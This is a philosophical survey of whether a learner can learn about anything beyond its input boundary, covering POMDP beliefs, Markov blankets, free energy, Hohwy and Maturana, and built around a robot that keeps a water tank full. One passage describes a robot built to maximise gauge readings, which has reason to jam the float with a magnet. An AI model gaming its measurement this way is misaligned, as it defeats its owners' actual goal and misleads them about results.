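# Whether learning can reach beyond an agent's own inputs

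## The claim and the argument for it

Anything that learns from experience, whether an animal, a person or a computer program, learns from signals that reach it, such as the firing of receptors in an eye, the pixels from a camera or the characters of a text. Philosophers, and more recently researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), disagree about what follows. Some conclude that whatever a learner picks up, including its rules and shortcuts, is only about those signals, so it could never need to learn anything beyond them. Others think a learner uses the signals to find out about the things that produce them.

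Parts of the first view appear in empiricist philosophy, in theories of the brain, and in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents that learn by trial and error to collect a reward. No single author defends the whole view. Together, the parts form a five-step argument, and the first three steps are much safer than the last two.

### A tank and a gauge

Suppose a robot has to keep a water tank full by opening and shutting an inlet valve. Its only information about the tank is a number from 0 to 10, which a gauge on the tank's side sends along a wire every few seconds.

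The end of the wire is the robot's *input boundary*, the line across which signals reach a learner. Those signals, here the numbers, are the robot's *inputs*, and anything beyond the boundary affects the robot only through them. The water level is a *hidden cause*, meaning that it lies outside the boundary and affects the inputs without being one of them. Statisticians would call it a latent variable. The condition of the gauge is another hidden cause, since its float may stick. Psychologists of perception make a related distinction between the *proximal stimulus*, which is the pattern of energy at the sensor, such as the image on a retina, and the *distal object*, which is the thing in the world that causes it, such as a chair. For the robot, the voltage at the end of the wire is the proximal stimulus and the water is the distal object.

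The *content* of a mental or learned state is what the state is about, and so what would make it correct or mistaken. Suppose training has given the robot an internal state that makes it shut the valve. A stuck float can make that state false if its content is "the tank is full", but not if its content is "the gauge reads 10". The robot also has a *prior*, which is the set of assumptions or probabilities it holds before the inputs in question arrive, such as the assumption that floats seldom stick.

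LaValle, Center and colleagues (2023) formalize this kind of set-up in *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering*. They draw a boundary between an agent's internal "brain" and an external world that includes the agent's own body. A sensor mapping *h* takes each external state *x* to an observation *y* = *h*(*x*), and the preimage of *y* is the set of all external states that could have caused it. For example, the preimage of a reading of 10 includes both a full tank with a working gauge and a half-empty tank with the float jammed at the top. They remark that such many-to-one mappings are by far the more common case.

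### States, observations and beliefs

The standard model in AI for an agent that receives observations but never the states behind them is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra applied it to AI with techniques from operations research in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998). *QMDP-Net* (2017) defines a POMDP as a set *S* of states, a set *A* of actions, a set *O* of observations, and three functions. *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. *Z*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) is the probability of observing *o* when action *a* leads to *s′*. *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*.

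Since the agent does not know its state, it keeps a belief *b*, a probability for every state, and revises it after each action and observation:

$$b_t(s') = \eta \, Z(s', a_t, o_t) \sum_{s} T(s, a_t, s') \, b_{t-1}(s)$$

The sum updates the old belief to account for the action, *Z* weights each possible state by how probable it makes the new observation, and η rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, suppose the tank is either full or low, and the robot begins 90 per cent sure that it is full. With the valve shut, a full tank runs low one time in ten, so before the next reading the robot should be 81 per cent sure. The gauge then reads "full". It always reads "full" when the tank is full, but it also sticks there one time in five when the tank is low. The weights are therefore 0.81 for a full tank and 0.19 × 0.2 = 0.038 for a low one, and after rescaling, the robot's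 belief that the tank is full rises to about 96 per cent.

A robot that had begun at even odds would reach only 80 per cent on the same reading, so the prior matters. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) lists the prior as the belief an agent has before any observation or action. The running belief is a sufficient statistic, which means it summarises the initial belief and all past observations, so the agent need not store them. A robot that instead treated the latest reading as the state could do arbitrarily badly, because two conditions of the tank that look alike may call for opposite actions.

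In a POMDP, the reward depends on the state. A designer can write *R* so that the robot earns a point for every minute the tank is full, whatever the gauge shows. The definition of a POMDP doesn't require the robot to receive these points as a signal.

A rival account has no hidden states. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) defines an environment by its actions, its observations and a function ρ(*o* | *h*, *a*), which gives the probability of each observation given the history *h* so far and the latest action *a*. The environment's inner workings may be arbitrarily complex, but a designer can treat it as drawing observations from ρ. The prior ranges over possible functions ρ, and reward is a function of histories, actions and observations. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) uses even simpler definitions. An interface is a pair of finite sets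 of signals, and agent and environment are both functions from histories to probabilities over the next signal, so swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment.

The choice between these notations matters to the dispute. Suppose a second tank is cracked and always dry, and its gauge has no float, only a circuit that logs the valve's movements and sends the numbers an intact tank would have produced. In a POMDP the two tanks occupy different states and can be assigned different rewards. In the notation of Lu and colleagues they have the same ρ, so they are one environment, and no reward function can favour the tank with water in it. Lu and colleagues are concerned with using data efficiently and draw no conclusion about what underlies ρ. But somebody who works only in their notation will find it hard even to write down a preference for a full tank rather than a full reading.

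### What the robot might need to learn

A *learning demand* is something an agent has not yet learned but needs, or has reason, to learn. The term is not standard in any of these fields, and it can conflate four questions: where the agent's evidence comes from, where the agent measures its errors, what its learned states are about, and what it wants.

The robot's evidence comes down the wire. So, normally, does its measure of error, since it can predict a 7, receive a 5 and adjust. Even these two can come apart, though. A technician in the workshop might check the robot's estimates with a dipstick and adjust its settings accordingly, and then somebody is measuring error at the water while the robot's evidence about the level still comes from the gauge. (One can reply that the corrections are a further input. Then the robot has two input channels, and the question of error moves to the new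 one.)

The robot's aim is also a separate matter, because two robots with the same wire and the same learning rule can have different aims. Suppose one is built to keep the tank full and the other to keep the reading at 10, and each has a magnet that can hold the float at the top. The robot built for the reading has every reason to use the magnet, while the robot built for the tank has reason to leave it alone and to find out whether the float has jammed. The aim also doesn't determine what the robot's states are about. A robot that aims only at high readings may still have states about the water, because tracking the water is a good way to predict the gauge. An owner who wants a full tank may install a plain switch that opens the valve whenever the reading drops below 9, and that switch may have no state about water at all.

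### The five steps

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Experience changes a learner only through its input boundary.
2. The learner can correct itself only against its inputs.
3. It cannot tell apart two worlds that would give it the same inputs whatever it did.
4. So what it learns concerns its inputs.
5. So it can have no need to learn anything else.

Step 1 is nearly true by definition. A technician could rewrite the robot's memory directly, without using the wire, but few people would call that experience. LaValle and colleagues similarly exclude drugs and brain-machine interfaces when they define perceptual illusions. The step also allows for a rich prior, since it concerns only what experience adds.

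Ring (2021) gives the clearest engineering statement of step 2 in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*. Ring's agent predicts only what it can measure and verify, which is its own stream of sensations and actions. The philosopher Hohwy makes the point about brains in *The self-evidencing brain*, saying that they can compare only predicted input with actual input. W. V. Quine started from the stimulation of a person's sensory receptors.

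The two tanks illustrate step 3. They are *observationally equivalent*, which means that they give the robot the same distribution of inputs whatever it does. Bayes's rule shows how complete the tie is. For any history *h* of valve movements and readings,

$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid h)}{P(\text{dry} \mid h)} = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{dry})}$$

because both tanks make *h* equally probable. A million readings leave the robot's relative confidence in the two exactly where its prior put it.

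### The weak claim and the strong one

Steps 1 to 3 support a weak claim, that all of a learner's evidence arrives at its boundary. Steps 4 and 5 make a strong claim, that the learner can learn about and want nothing except what arrives there. Many people accept the weak claim but not the strong one. The philosopher of science Norton (2026) holds that only experience can inform us of contingent facts, facts that might have been otherwise, and uses this idea to explain how science discovers so much about the world. Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, say that an agent builds its internal state from what its sensors pass on and not directly from the state of the world, but they still describe the end goal of learning as matching the useful parts of the world's structure.

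The two claims are closer together in reinforcement learning. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022), in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, expect all learning to rest on observation, action and reward, and not on variables internal to the environment. They grant that their environment is technically a POMDP but consider that formalism of little use for their purposes. Sutton openly defends the strong claim in a set of lecture slides, *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*. He argues that agents gain information about the world only through their sensors, so they know the world only through their experience, and therefore "everything we know about the world is a fact about our experience." He replies to the objection that some knowledge is built in by saying that this is true but irrelevant, because all knowledge is *about* experience, wherever it came from.

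The argument may slip from saying that an agent learns only through its inputs to saying that what it learns is only about them. An astronomer may know the moons of Jupiter only through a telescope, but it does not follow that the astronomer's knowledge is about the telescope. Sutton could answer that an astronomer can check the telescope by other means, whereas no learner can check all of its inputs at once. That is a fair answer, but it depends on a premise that Sutton does not state in the slides.

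### What the last two steps assume

Either of two premises would carry the argument to step 4. One is that a state can be about only those things the learner can check it against. The conclusion follows directly from this premise and step 2. Ring comes close to stating the premise in the "predictive knowledge hypothesis", which holds that all knowledge reduces to predictions about one's own sensorimotor stream. On this view, "My keys are in my pocket" amounts to "if I put my hand in my pocket, I will detect my keys". Ring makes such predictions precise as *forecasts*. A forecast specifies a way of behaving, conditions for starting and stopping, and a quantity to add up along the way or read off at the end. For the tank, the behaviour might be "keep the valve shut until the reading falls below 5", and the quantity might be the number of time steps that takes. The robot can run this test and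 score its own prediction.

Ring supports the hypothesis with a thought experiment in which twelve layers of forecasts lead from pixels and touch sensors up to something like rooms and floor plans. The construction is impressive, though Ring chose every forecast by hand and calls it a first step. It makes it plausible that predictions about inputs can serve as knowledge of how to get around a building. It doesn't settle the disputed question of whether the upper layers are about inputs, or are about rooms and merely consist of predictions. The checking premise also creates a problem for its defenders. Forecasts concern what *would* happen, and the robot will never test most of them, since it cannot, for example, open the valve and keep it shut at the same moment. If only an actual check gives a state its content, those untested forecasts have none. If a possible check is enough, defenders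 have to explain why lifting the lid of the tank doesn't count as one.

The other premise, which links step 3 to step 4, is that a state cannot be about one situation rather than another unless the learner can tell the two apart. Ring traces a related idea to the pragmatist philosopher William James, who held that a distinction between two things is useful only if the same actions lead to different observations. By that test, the difference between the sound tank and the dry one is useful to the owner who turns on the tap but not to the robot. A philosopher who thinks that a state's content depends on what normally causes it, or on what it was selected to track, will reject the premise and say that the robot's state is about water even though the robot could not detect a perfect fake.

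Even if step 4 is true, step 5 does not follow without another premise. The premise that nobody can need what they cannot get would be enough, but it is false in general, since a patient can need a drug that does not exist. If the robot's job is to keep the tank full and the tank is dry, the robot still needs to know about the crack, even though it has no way to find out.

A more promising premise is that the agent's goals are about inputs. Lu and colleagues treat information as a means to reward and not an end, so what an agent has reason to learn depends on what earns reward. Sutton and colleagues define the agent's ultimate goal by a reward signal it receives, and *Universal Intelligence* (2007) likewise counts reward as part of what the agent perceives. Nothing beyond the boundary matters for its own sake to an agent built that way, but things there may still matter as a means, since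 learning about cracks may be the surest way to get high readings next month. The premise also describes only one way to build an agent. Sutton acknowledges that people seem to want other things, such as raising a family or saving the planet, and that many in AI remain uneasy with reward for that reason.

All five steps also depend on the boundary having a definite place. The end of the wire was a natural choice for the robot, but an engineer who counts the gauge as part of the robot would put the boundary at the float. A jammed float would then be a fault inside the robot, and the number on the wire would be an internal state instead of an input.

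## Where the boundary of a learner lies

Nothing in the tank or the circuitry makes the end of the wire a better place for the input boundary than the float. An investigator therefore couldn't find the boundary by looking, although Step 1 makes it sound as if they could. If animals and people are like the robot in this respect, "outside" has no settled meaning until somebody chooses where to draw the boundary.

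### Markov blankets

The usual way to define such an edge mathematically is the *Markov blanket*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for reasoning about networks of uncertain variables. In these networks an arrow runs from each variable, the parent, to every variable that depends on it directly, its children. The Markov blanket of a variable *X* consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents:

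$$\mathrm{mb}(X) = \mathrm{pa}(X) \cup \mathrm{ch}(X) \cup \mathrm{copa}(X)$$

For anyone who knows the values of these variables, the rest of the network holds no further information about *X*.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the definition with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause motion, motion or a power surge can set off the alarm, and the alarm prompts the neighbours to phone. The blanket of "motion" contains its parents (the burglar and the cat), its child (the alarm) and the alarm's other parent (the power surge). The surge is included because it is a rival explanation for the alarm. If the alarm is ringing and there was no surge, something probably moved. The phone calls are excluded because they add no information about motion once you know that the alarm rang.

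The tank forms a similar network. The water level and any jam determine the float's position, which determines the number on the wire. That number determines the robot's internal state, which determines its command to the valve. The later water level depends on that command, the earlier level and how much water the household uses. The definition also works for a group of variables, if one counts only the parents, children and children's other parents that lie outside the group.

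| What counts as the learner | Its Markov blanket |
|---|---|
| Internal state | Number on the wire, valve command |
| Internal state and number on the wire | Position of the float, valve command |
| Internal state, number and float | Water level, jam, valve command |
| Internal state and valve command | Number on the wire, earlier and later water levels, household's use |

As we count first the number and then the float as part of the learner, its blanket moves outwards. Each of these blankets is correct, and the network gives no reason to prefer one. Step 1 is true of each, because the rest of the world affects the inside only through the blanket. Oddly, if we also count the valve command as part of the robot, the blanket includes the household's use of water, such as somebody running a bath upstairs.

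### Moving the line in reinforcement learning

A program that learns to play video games from the screen often shrinks the image before its neural network processes it. An engineer can treat the shrinking as part of the game or as part of the player. Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that many learning algorithms run identically either way, but the quantities theorists use to analyse them depend on this choice. One of these is the optimal value function *Q*\*(*s*, *a*), the highest total future reward an agent can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards counting for less.

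Jiang works through a very small case. There are two equally likely states and only one action, which earns a reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. The learner can represent only one value function, which predicts 0.5 in both. A standard type of theorem guarantees that its average reward *v* satisfies

$$v \geq v^{*} - 2\sqrt{C(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})}$$

where *v*\* is the best possible average, ε is the error left over from fitting the data (here zero), and *C* reflects how well the data cover the actions (here 1). The remaining term, ε with the subscript "approx", is the average squared gap between *Q*\* and the closest function the learner can represent. If the boundary lets the two states through as different, the true values are 1 and 0, the squared gap is 0.25, and the theorem guarantees only 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. That is worthless, since no reward is below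 zero. If the boundary merges the states, the learner faces a single state that pays out half the time, its prediction is exactly right, and the theorem guarantees 0.5. The learner in fact averages 0.5 in both descriptions.

Moving the boundary can also change the best policy. Suppose every episode ends in one of two states, where state A gives a reward only for pressing button A and state B only for pressing button B. The agent's earlier choices set the probability of state A, somewhere between a half and one. An agent that can see which state it has reached will always press the right button, so its earlier choices don't matter. An agent that cannot see this should press A every time and work beforehand to make state A likely. Only the second agent has reason to learn how its early choices affect the ending, so moving the boundary has given the agent something more to learn. Jiang concludes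 that when programs learn by imitation, demonstrations by an agent that sees more can be useless to one that sees less.

At the extreme, a theorist can include the outcome of every future random event in the starting state, which makes the environment deterministic. The best policy is then that of an agent who knows all the outcomes in advance.

Some facts don't depend on where the learner's boundary is drawn. Anybody can measure the average reward of a fixed policy by running it and averaging the results. A learner whose functions give two states the same value will also treat them alike wherever an engineer draws the boundary. Jiang uses this second fact to build an analysis that refers to states only through the functions the learner can represent, and so gives the same guarantee under every boundary. A defender of step 3 can therefore appeal to a fact about which differences a learner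 can respond to, but that fact concerns the learner's abilities and doesn't determine where the learner ends.

### Four conditions of agency

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends the point from boundaries to agents in general. It uses four conditions of agency, taken largely from earlier work by Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that judging whether a system meets each of these conditions requires first making a choice that the system does not dictate. They call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

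Jiang gives the example of a learner built on a neural network, where the agent could be the whole network along with its random number generator, or only the last few layers. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the causal model includes, and in some cases one reasonable choice of variables reveals an agent while another does not.

It is too easy to attribute goals to a system. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves exactly like one whose goal is to set the room to 20 degrees, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. We need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to separate serious goals from trivial ones. Whether a system counts as adapting also depends on the standard used. A switch that opens a valve at low readings and shuts it at high ones changes its output as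 its input changes, but it always follows the same rule.

Abel and colleagues say their argument is purely philosophical, with neither a rigorous definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof. They establish that these judgements need a standard, but their examples support less well their further claim that the choice of standard is arbitrary. People can't agree on whether a switch is adaptive until they define "adaptive", but the same is true of most words, and some definitions may be much more useful than others for predicting what a system will do. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible way to choose a frame. They also allow that the boundary may differ in kind from the other three conditions, because choosing it settles which system is being discussed.

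### A stick and a notebook

Abel and colleagues borrow a harder case from the physicist Niels Bohr, that of a person holding a stick. When the person uses the stick to feel their way along a dark passage, it naturally seems to be part of what senses, with the boundary at its tip. When the person checks the stick for cracks, the boundary seems to lie at their fingers. The stick and the person's body are the same in both cases, and only the activity differs.

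The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in 1998 with a thought experiment about Otto, a man with mild Alzheimer's disease who writes down in a notebook what he would otherwise forget. They argued that the entries do for Otto what stored memories do for other people, so he believes what is in the notebook even while it is shut. According to Suzuki, Miyahara and Miyazono's commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, Clark requires that Otto reliably has the notebook to hand and usually consults it, accepts its contents more or less automatically, and can get at them easily. They add that Otto would meet these conditions only after practice had made using the notebook a habit.

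Suppose somebody secretly changes an address in Otto's notebook. If the notebook is outside Otto, he will receive a misleading input the next time he opens it, and step 1 applies as usual. If the notebook is part of Otto, somebody has rewritten his memory without sending him any input, as a technician could rewrite the robot's. The physical change is the same in both cases, so whether Otto "learned" the false address through his inputs depends on where one draws his boundary.

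Hohwy, who places the edge of the mind at the sensory receptors, objects that counting the notebook both as part of Otto and as something Otto perceives seems to create two overlapping agents. Clark (2017), in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, replies that biological boundaries are multiple and movable. A liver cell, the liver and the animal each have an edge, and which edge matters depends on what one wants to explain. Edges also shift during a life. People who lose their spectacles or cane have to manage with poorer evidence, but nobody thinks they have become different people. When a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, no single blanket lasts through the change. Clark therefore identifies an agent with a continuing process that rebuilds its own boundaries.

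This is a good answer to the worry about too many agents, and it makes a fixed boundary at the skin or the receptors look like one option among several. It does not challenge the weak claim, because Clark accepts that there will be some blanket for a given purpose at a given moment, and that an agent cannot distinguish between two worlds beyond it that would produce the same exchanges across it.

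### Tools for modelling or real edges

Some researchers have hoped that Markov blankets would reveal where living things and minds really end. Most of them work with the free energy principle, a framework developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues. It holds that anything that persists must keep a quantity called free energy low, which roughly measures how badly its sensory states fit its model of the world. In 2013 Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of particles attracting and repelling one another in a fluid. He labelled the eight most closely linked particles "internal" and worked out their Markov blanket. The blanket particles formed a shell around the internal ones, rather like a cell membrane.

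Bruineberg and colleagues think that many who followed Friston mistook features of a model for features of the world. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model in the way that contour lines are features of a map, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be the real edges of things. The mathematics of Pearl blankets is sound, but in their view it doesn't support Friston blankets without extra philosophical assumptions.

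They offer the knee-jerk reflex as a counterexample. Either a command from the patient's brain or a tap from the doctor's hammer can trigger the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. If the brain's command is internal, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is that child's other parent. The hammer is therefore part of the patient's blanket, just as the bath was part of the robot's. Spiegel, a physician, replied in a commentary that the true reflex doesn't involve the patient's intentions, and that the puzzle disappears without them. But Spiegel thinks strange boundaries return once the model includes the muscle and other bodily conditions that affect the reflex.

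Their other objection is that a blanket depends on the model. A finer model of the knee would put the tendon and the sensory nerve between the hammer and the spine, which would move the blanket. In the soup, the result depended on including only electrochemical forces and on how strong a link had to be to count. Choosing the last cause before the brain doesn't settle where the boundary lies either. Bruineberg and colleagues quote Anderson, who argues that this approach leads inwards to the chemicals at the nearest synapse or the ions at the last gate, because there is always a closer cause.

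Free-energy theorists replied in commentaries published with the article. Friston says that the two kinds of blanket are the same mathematical object in different settings, since his version applies to systems that change over time. He confirms that he means to model the actual boundaries of living systems. He also says that no blanket is privileged, but that blankets aren't arbitrary, because nature has many real divisions. Ramstead agrees about the mathematics but treats the blankets as useful fictions, like other models in physics. That position is more modest than the one in a 2019 paper with Ramstead as lead author, which called its claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological". *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) welcomes the distinction between blankets as tools and blankets as real boundaries,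 but prefers a continuum to a sharp divide.

The most useful comments seem to come from two philosophers outside this group. Sprevak argues that a boundary can be real even though someone must first specify the kind of agent they mean. A person's average coffee consumption is a fact about that person, although someone has to decide how to measure it. Facchin argues that a blanket can't be used to discover a system, because one has to choose the system's internal variables before working out what surrounds them. The table for the tank supports this, since each row starts with a choice of learner. The two points are compatible. Each creature may have several real boundaries, but nobody finds them by calculating a blanket.

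Friston's concession matters most for step 1. If no blanket is privileged, even the theory that uses blankets to explain the most does not give each learner a single input boundary.

### What evolution and designers build in

The robot's assumption that floats seldom stick came from its designer, not through the wire. Animals have similar built-in traits. Clark mentions that some simple organisms may survive through genetically fixed responses to their surroundings, and a caterpillar's genes prepare it to drink nectar later in life, though it has never tasted any. These traits suit the outside world, but they did not come from the individual's own inputs.

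Since step 1 allows for a rich prior, built-in structure is no exception to it, but it does limit what the step can support. Somebody who argues that a learner's states must be about its inputs, because everything in the learner came from its inputs, is relying on a false premise. (Sutton's reply about built-in knowledge avoids this mistake, but it then needs support from somewhere other than step 1.)

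A defender could instead draw the boundary around the whole lineage and treat natural selection as a form of learning. Suppose eating a bright red berry kills a bird before it feels ill. No bird can learn from eating the berry, but over many generations the species may come to avoid red berries. The lineage has then learned something through births and deaths that no bird learned through its senses. This preserves the claim that all knowledge enters through a boundary, but it doesn't show that knowledge is confined to sensory signals, because the lineage's boundary is not made of receptors.

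In designed systems, even what counts as built in depends on where the boundary between the learner and its environment is drawn. An engineer who shrinks the images from a video game has supplied the knowledge that fine detail seldom matters. This knowledge is built into the player if the shrinking is part of the player, but if the shrinking is part of the game, the player just has a less detailed environment.

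### Fixing the line

When a programmer specifies which numbers an agent will receive, "outside the interface" has an exact meaning, and much work in reinforcement learning needs nothing more. The phrase causes problems when people use it to draw conclusions about what the agent needs. One such conclusion is that the robot doesn't need to learn about anything outside its boundary. If the boundary is the end of the wire, this implies that the robot doesn't need to learn where the float is. If the boundary encloses the float, the float's position is an internal state, and the claim no longer rules out that need. The robot, the tank and the job are the same in both descriptions, so the choice of boundary can't determine whether the robot needs to know about the float.

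The defender might answer that the line belongs at the point where the least information gets through. This answer has some merit, because no stage between the water and the robot's internal state can add information about the water that the stage before it lacked. The innermost stage therefore limits what the robot can find out. But Anderson's regress applies here too, since behind the end of the wire are a circuit that converts the voltage, then a memory register, then the first layer of a network. If the line is drawn as far in as possible, the robot's "inputs" are its own internal states, and step 4 becomes the claim that the robot learns only about itself, which few people who find the argument attractive have in mind.

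The weak claim doesn't depend on where one draws the boundary, because anything the learner finds out from experience about the outside has to cross it. Steps 2 and 3 can therefore start from any reasonable boundary, as long as it stays fixed throughout the argument.

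## Correcting errors by inputs alone

According to step 2, a learner can correct itself only against its inputs. If so, a robot that misjudges the water level can discover its mistake only when it wrongly predicts the gauge reading. Hohwy defends this step for brains, and the biologist Humberto Maturana defends a more extreme claim about nervous systems. Sutton and others have based a research programme in reinforcement learning on step 2. They disagree about what a learner achieves when its errors shrink.

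### The evidentiary boundary

Hohwy starts from the theory that the brain does only one thing, which is to reduce prediction error, the difference between the sensory input that its model leads it to expect and the input that arrives. In perception the brain revises the model. In action it holds on to the prediction and moves the body until the input agrees. In attention it gives more weight to the errors it expects to be reliable. Hohwy assumes this theory without arguing for it, and reasons roughly as follows:

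- To correct its model, a brain has to compare the model with something.
- It cannot compare the model with the world, because it has no access to the world apart from the model and the senses.
- It can compare the input it predicted with the input it received.
- So its evidence for any hypothesis is the input that the hypothesis explains.
- No further input can answer a doubt about what is producing the whole of the input.

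The fourth point comes from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. Suppose you see a footprint in the snow outside your window. A burglar would explain the print, and the print is in turn your evidence for the burglar. This circle is harmless until somebody suggests that hoaxers made the print. You can't answer them by citing the burglar, because your belief in the burglar rests on the print. You could look for other evidence, such as a forced window. But if the doubt extends to everything a brain ever receives, there is no other evidence. Hohwy concludes that the brain sits behind an "evidentiary boundary". It can only infer what lies beyond, and it can't rule out that an evil scientist is producing all of its input.

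Hohwy takes this to mean that anyone who accepts Bayesian inference must accept scepticism about the external world. In a later paper, *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, he says that evidence never justifies a perceptual belief if it cannot exclude the belief's being false. This standard is very demanding. The robot that was 96 per cent sure of a full tank couldn't exclude a stuck float either, but most people would say that the reading justified its confidence. The possibility of hoaxers casts doubt only on what made the footprint, not on whether there is one, so it is a rival explanation like any other. Somebody who knows that burglars are more common than hoaxers has a reason to prefer the burglar explanation. The evil scientist is a harder case only because no input will ever count against that explanation, which is the same point as step 3.

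### How reducing the error can track the cause

Hohwy doesn't conclude that brains know only their inputs. He says that reducing prediction error in the right way is guaranteed to approximate the true state of affairs, malfunction and evil scientists aside. The mathematics behind this uses the quantity called free energy. Let *q*(*s*) be the learner's present belief about a hidden cause *s*, and let *p*(*o*, *s*) be the probability that its model gives to that cause together with the input *o*. Then

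$$F(q) = \sum_s q(s)\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big) - \ln p(o)$$

The first expression contains only the learner's belief, its model and its input, so a learner can calculate it without access to the cause. In the second expression, *D* measures how far the learner's belief is from the one that Bayes's rule would give, and it is never negative. The last term doesn't depend on the belief. Adjusting the belief to lower *F* therefore lowers *D*, which moves the learner towards the Bayesian answer.

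In the earlier example, the robot was 81 per cent sure of a full tank just before the gauge read "full", and *p*(*o*, *s*) was 0.81 for a full tank and 0.038 for a low one. If the robot leaves its belief at 81 per cent, *F* is 0.19 × ln 5, or about 0.31. If it raises its belief to 95.5 per cent, *F* falls to its minimum of about 0.16. Bayes's rule also gave 95.5 per cent, and the robot has reached that figure without looking at the water.

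The guarantee depends on how accurate the model is, though. If floats stick far more often than the robot's model allows, the minimum will be in the wrong place. Over many readings the robot may be able to correct this too, provided its model can represent the true rate and the readings depend on that rate. Hohwy himself compares the situation to sampling rainfall, where the mean of the samples carries information about the rain but is very different from the rain itself.

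It is a further claim that brains, or living things in general, carry out this calculation. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) finds that a published argument does not support its conclusion that the states inside any Markov blanket will appear to encode Bayesian beliefs about what lies outside. This criticism doesn't affect the formula, machines designed to use it, or later versions of the principle, which attribute the beliefs to the most likely internal states given the blanket. But it does mean we can't assume that a system infers anything just because it has a boundary and persists for a long time.

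### What action adds

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach imagined an observer shut inside a cube with translucent walls. The shapes of five birds outside appear on one wall and, through mirrors, on another, so the observer sees ten moving shapes. Since the two sets of shapes move together, Reichenbach thought the observer could infer a common cause beyond the walls. Elliott Sober objected that this assumes a common cause is more likely than a coincidence. He thought an observer who could act would be better off. If the observer holds one shape still and the other keeps moving, the first is not causing the second, which is some evidence that something else is moving both. Hohwy agrees that acting helps, but points out that the observer still makes every inference inside the cube, and that an evil demon could be the common cause.

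Hohwy then argues that your actions constrain the demon. When you try to raise your arm, the demon must supply the sight and feeling of a raised arm, or your predictions will start to fail. If they keep succeeding, something beyond the boundary must stand in the causal and statistical relations that your model describes, even if it is only the demon's machinery. Hohwy sets aside a demon who guesses your predictions by luck and one who foresees everything. He also suggests that these relations determine what your states are about. An "arm" is whatever tends to go up when "friends" are near and tends not to when something heavy rests on it, and "friends" is defined similarly. Such a state is about causes beyond the boundary even in the demon's world. So Hohwy accepts step 2 and most of step 3, but his account does not support step 4.

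Fabry (2017), in *Transcending the evidentiary boundary*, objects that Hohwy argues for his boundary by analogy, and that the analogy is too weak to show that we must explain prediction error minimisation purely by what happens inside the brain. Fabry would let explanations refer to the body and its interactions as well. Burr and Jones also defend embodied cognition against Hohwy, though they allow that he may be right to reject some of its specific theses. These objections seem strong against Hohwy's claim that the mind is confined to the skull. They seem weaker against step 2, because a learner that includes the whole body, or a stick, still has to compare what it expected with the input it received. Clark thinks the sceptical point has no bearing on whether minds are embodied.

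### A nervous system without inputs

Maturana (1978), in *Biology of Language*, gives the nervous system even less contact with the world. He defines it as a closed network of neurons, in which every change of activity leads only to further changes of activity. In his account, muscles and sense organs don't open the network, because when a motor neuron moves an arm and the eye registers the movement, the environment only completes the loop between one set of neurons and another. Outside events can trigger changes in the network, but its own structure determines what those changes are. Maturana developed this idea, often called operational closure, with his colleague Francisco Varela.

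Maturana illustrates this with a pilot who lands by instruments in heavy fog. Friends congratulate the pilot on a wonderful landing, but the pilot is baffled because he only kept some readings in a certain sequence. The flight exists only for the friends, who could observe the plane in its surroundings. Similarly, someone who watches an animal come to cope with its environment may say that it has learned about that environment. Maturana calls any description of learning as acquiring a representation of the environment "merely metaphorical". Mistakes also exist only for observers. Neurons always do what their structure makes them do, so nothing in the network has gone wrong when an animal steps off a ledge. A closed network also can't distinguish a perception from a hallucination.

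Maturana's claim is stronger than step 2 needs, and in a way it contradicts step 2. In Hohwy's account, the brain reduces an error that it measures against its input. Maturana holds that the nervous system has neither an error nor an input, because "inside" and "outside" exist only for an observer.

In *Biology of Cognition*, Maturana (1970) cites an experiment by Held and Hein as evidence. Cats that grew up in darkness, and were in the light only while another cat carried them, did not learn to control their movements by sight. Maturana infers that a normal cat establishes correlations between its muscles and its senses rather than learning to handle an environment. The experiment suggests that cats have to move themselves to learn to use their eyes. But a cat might learn the layout of a room by learning such correlations, and the carried cats had no chance to do either, so the result doesn't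 show which description is right.

Closure also depends partly on the choice of description. An engineer could treat the robot, valve, water, float and wire as one loop and say that the robot responds only to its own activity. But when somebody runs a bath upstairs, the loop changes course because of something outside it. Maturana would call the bath a "perturbation", which keeps the network closed by definition. He also needs the outside world to explain success. As he says, the pilot's routine amounts to a landing only if the plane's structure matches that of its surroundings. In his view, the history that produced such a match explains how a system came to exist, not how it operates now. A biologist can accept this account of the mechanism and still say that a rat has learned where the food is, because the position of the food explains why the same mechanism succeeds in one maze and fails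 in another.

### Keys, locks and the charge of self-refutation

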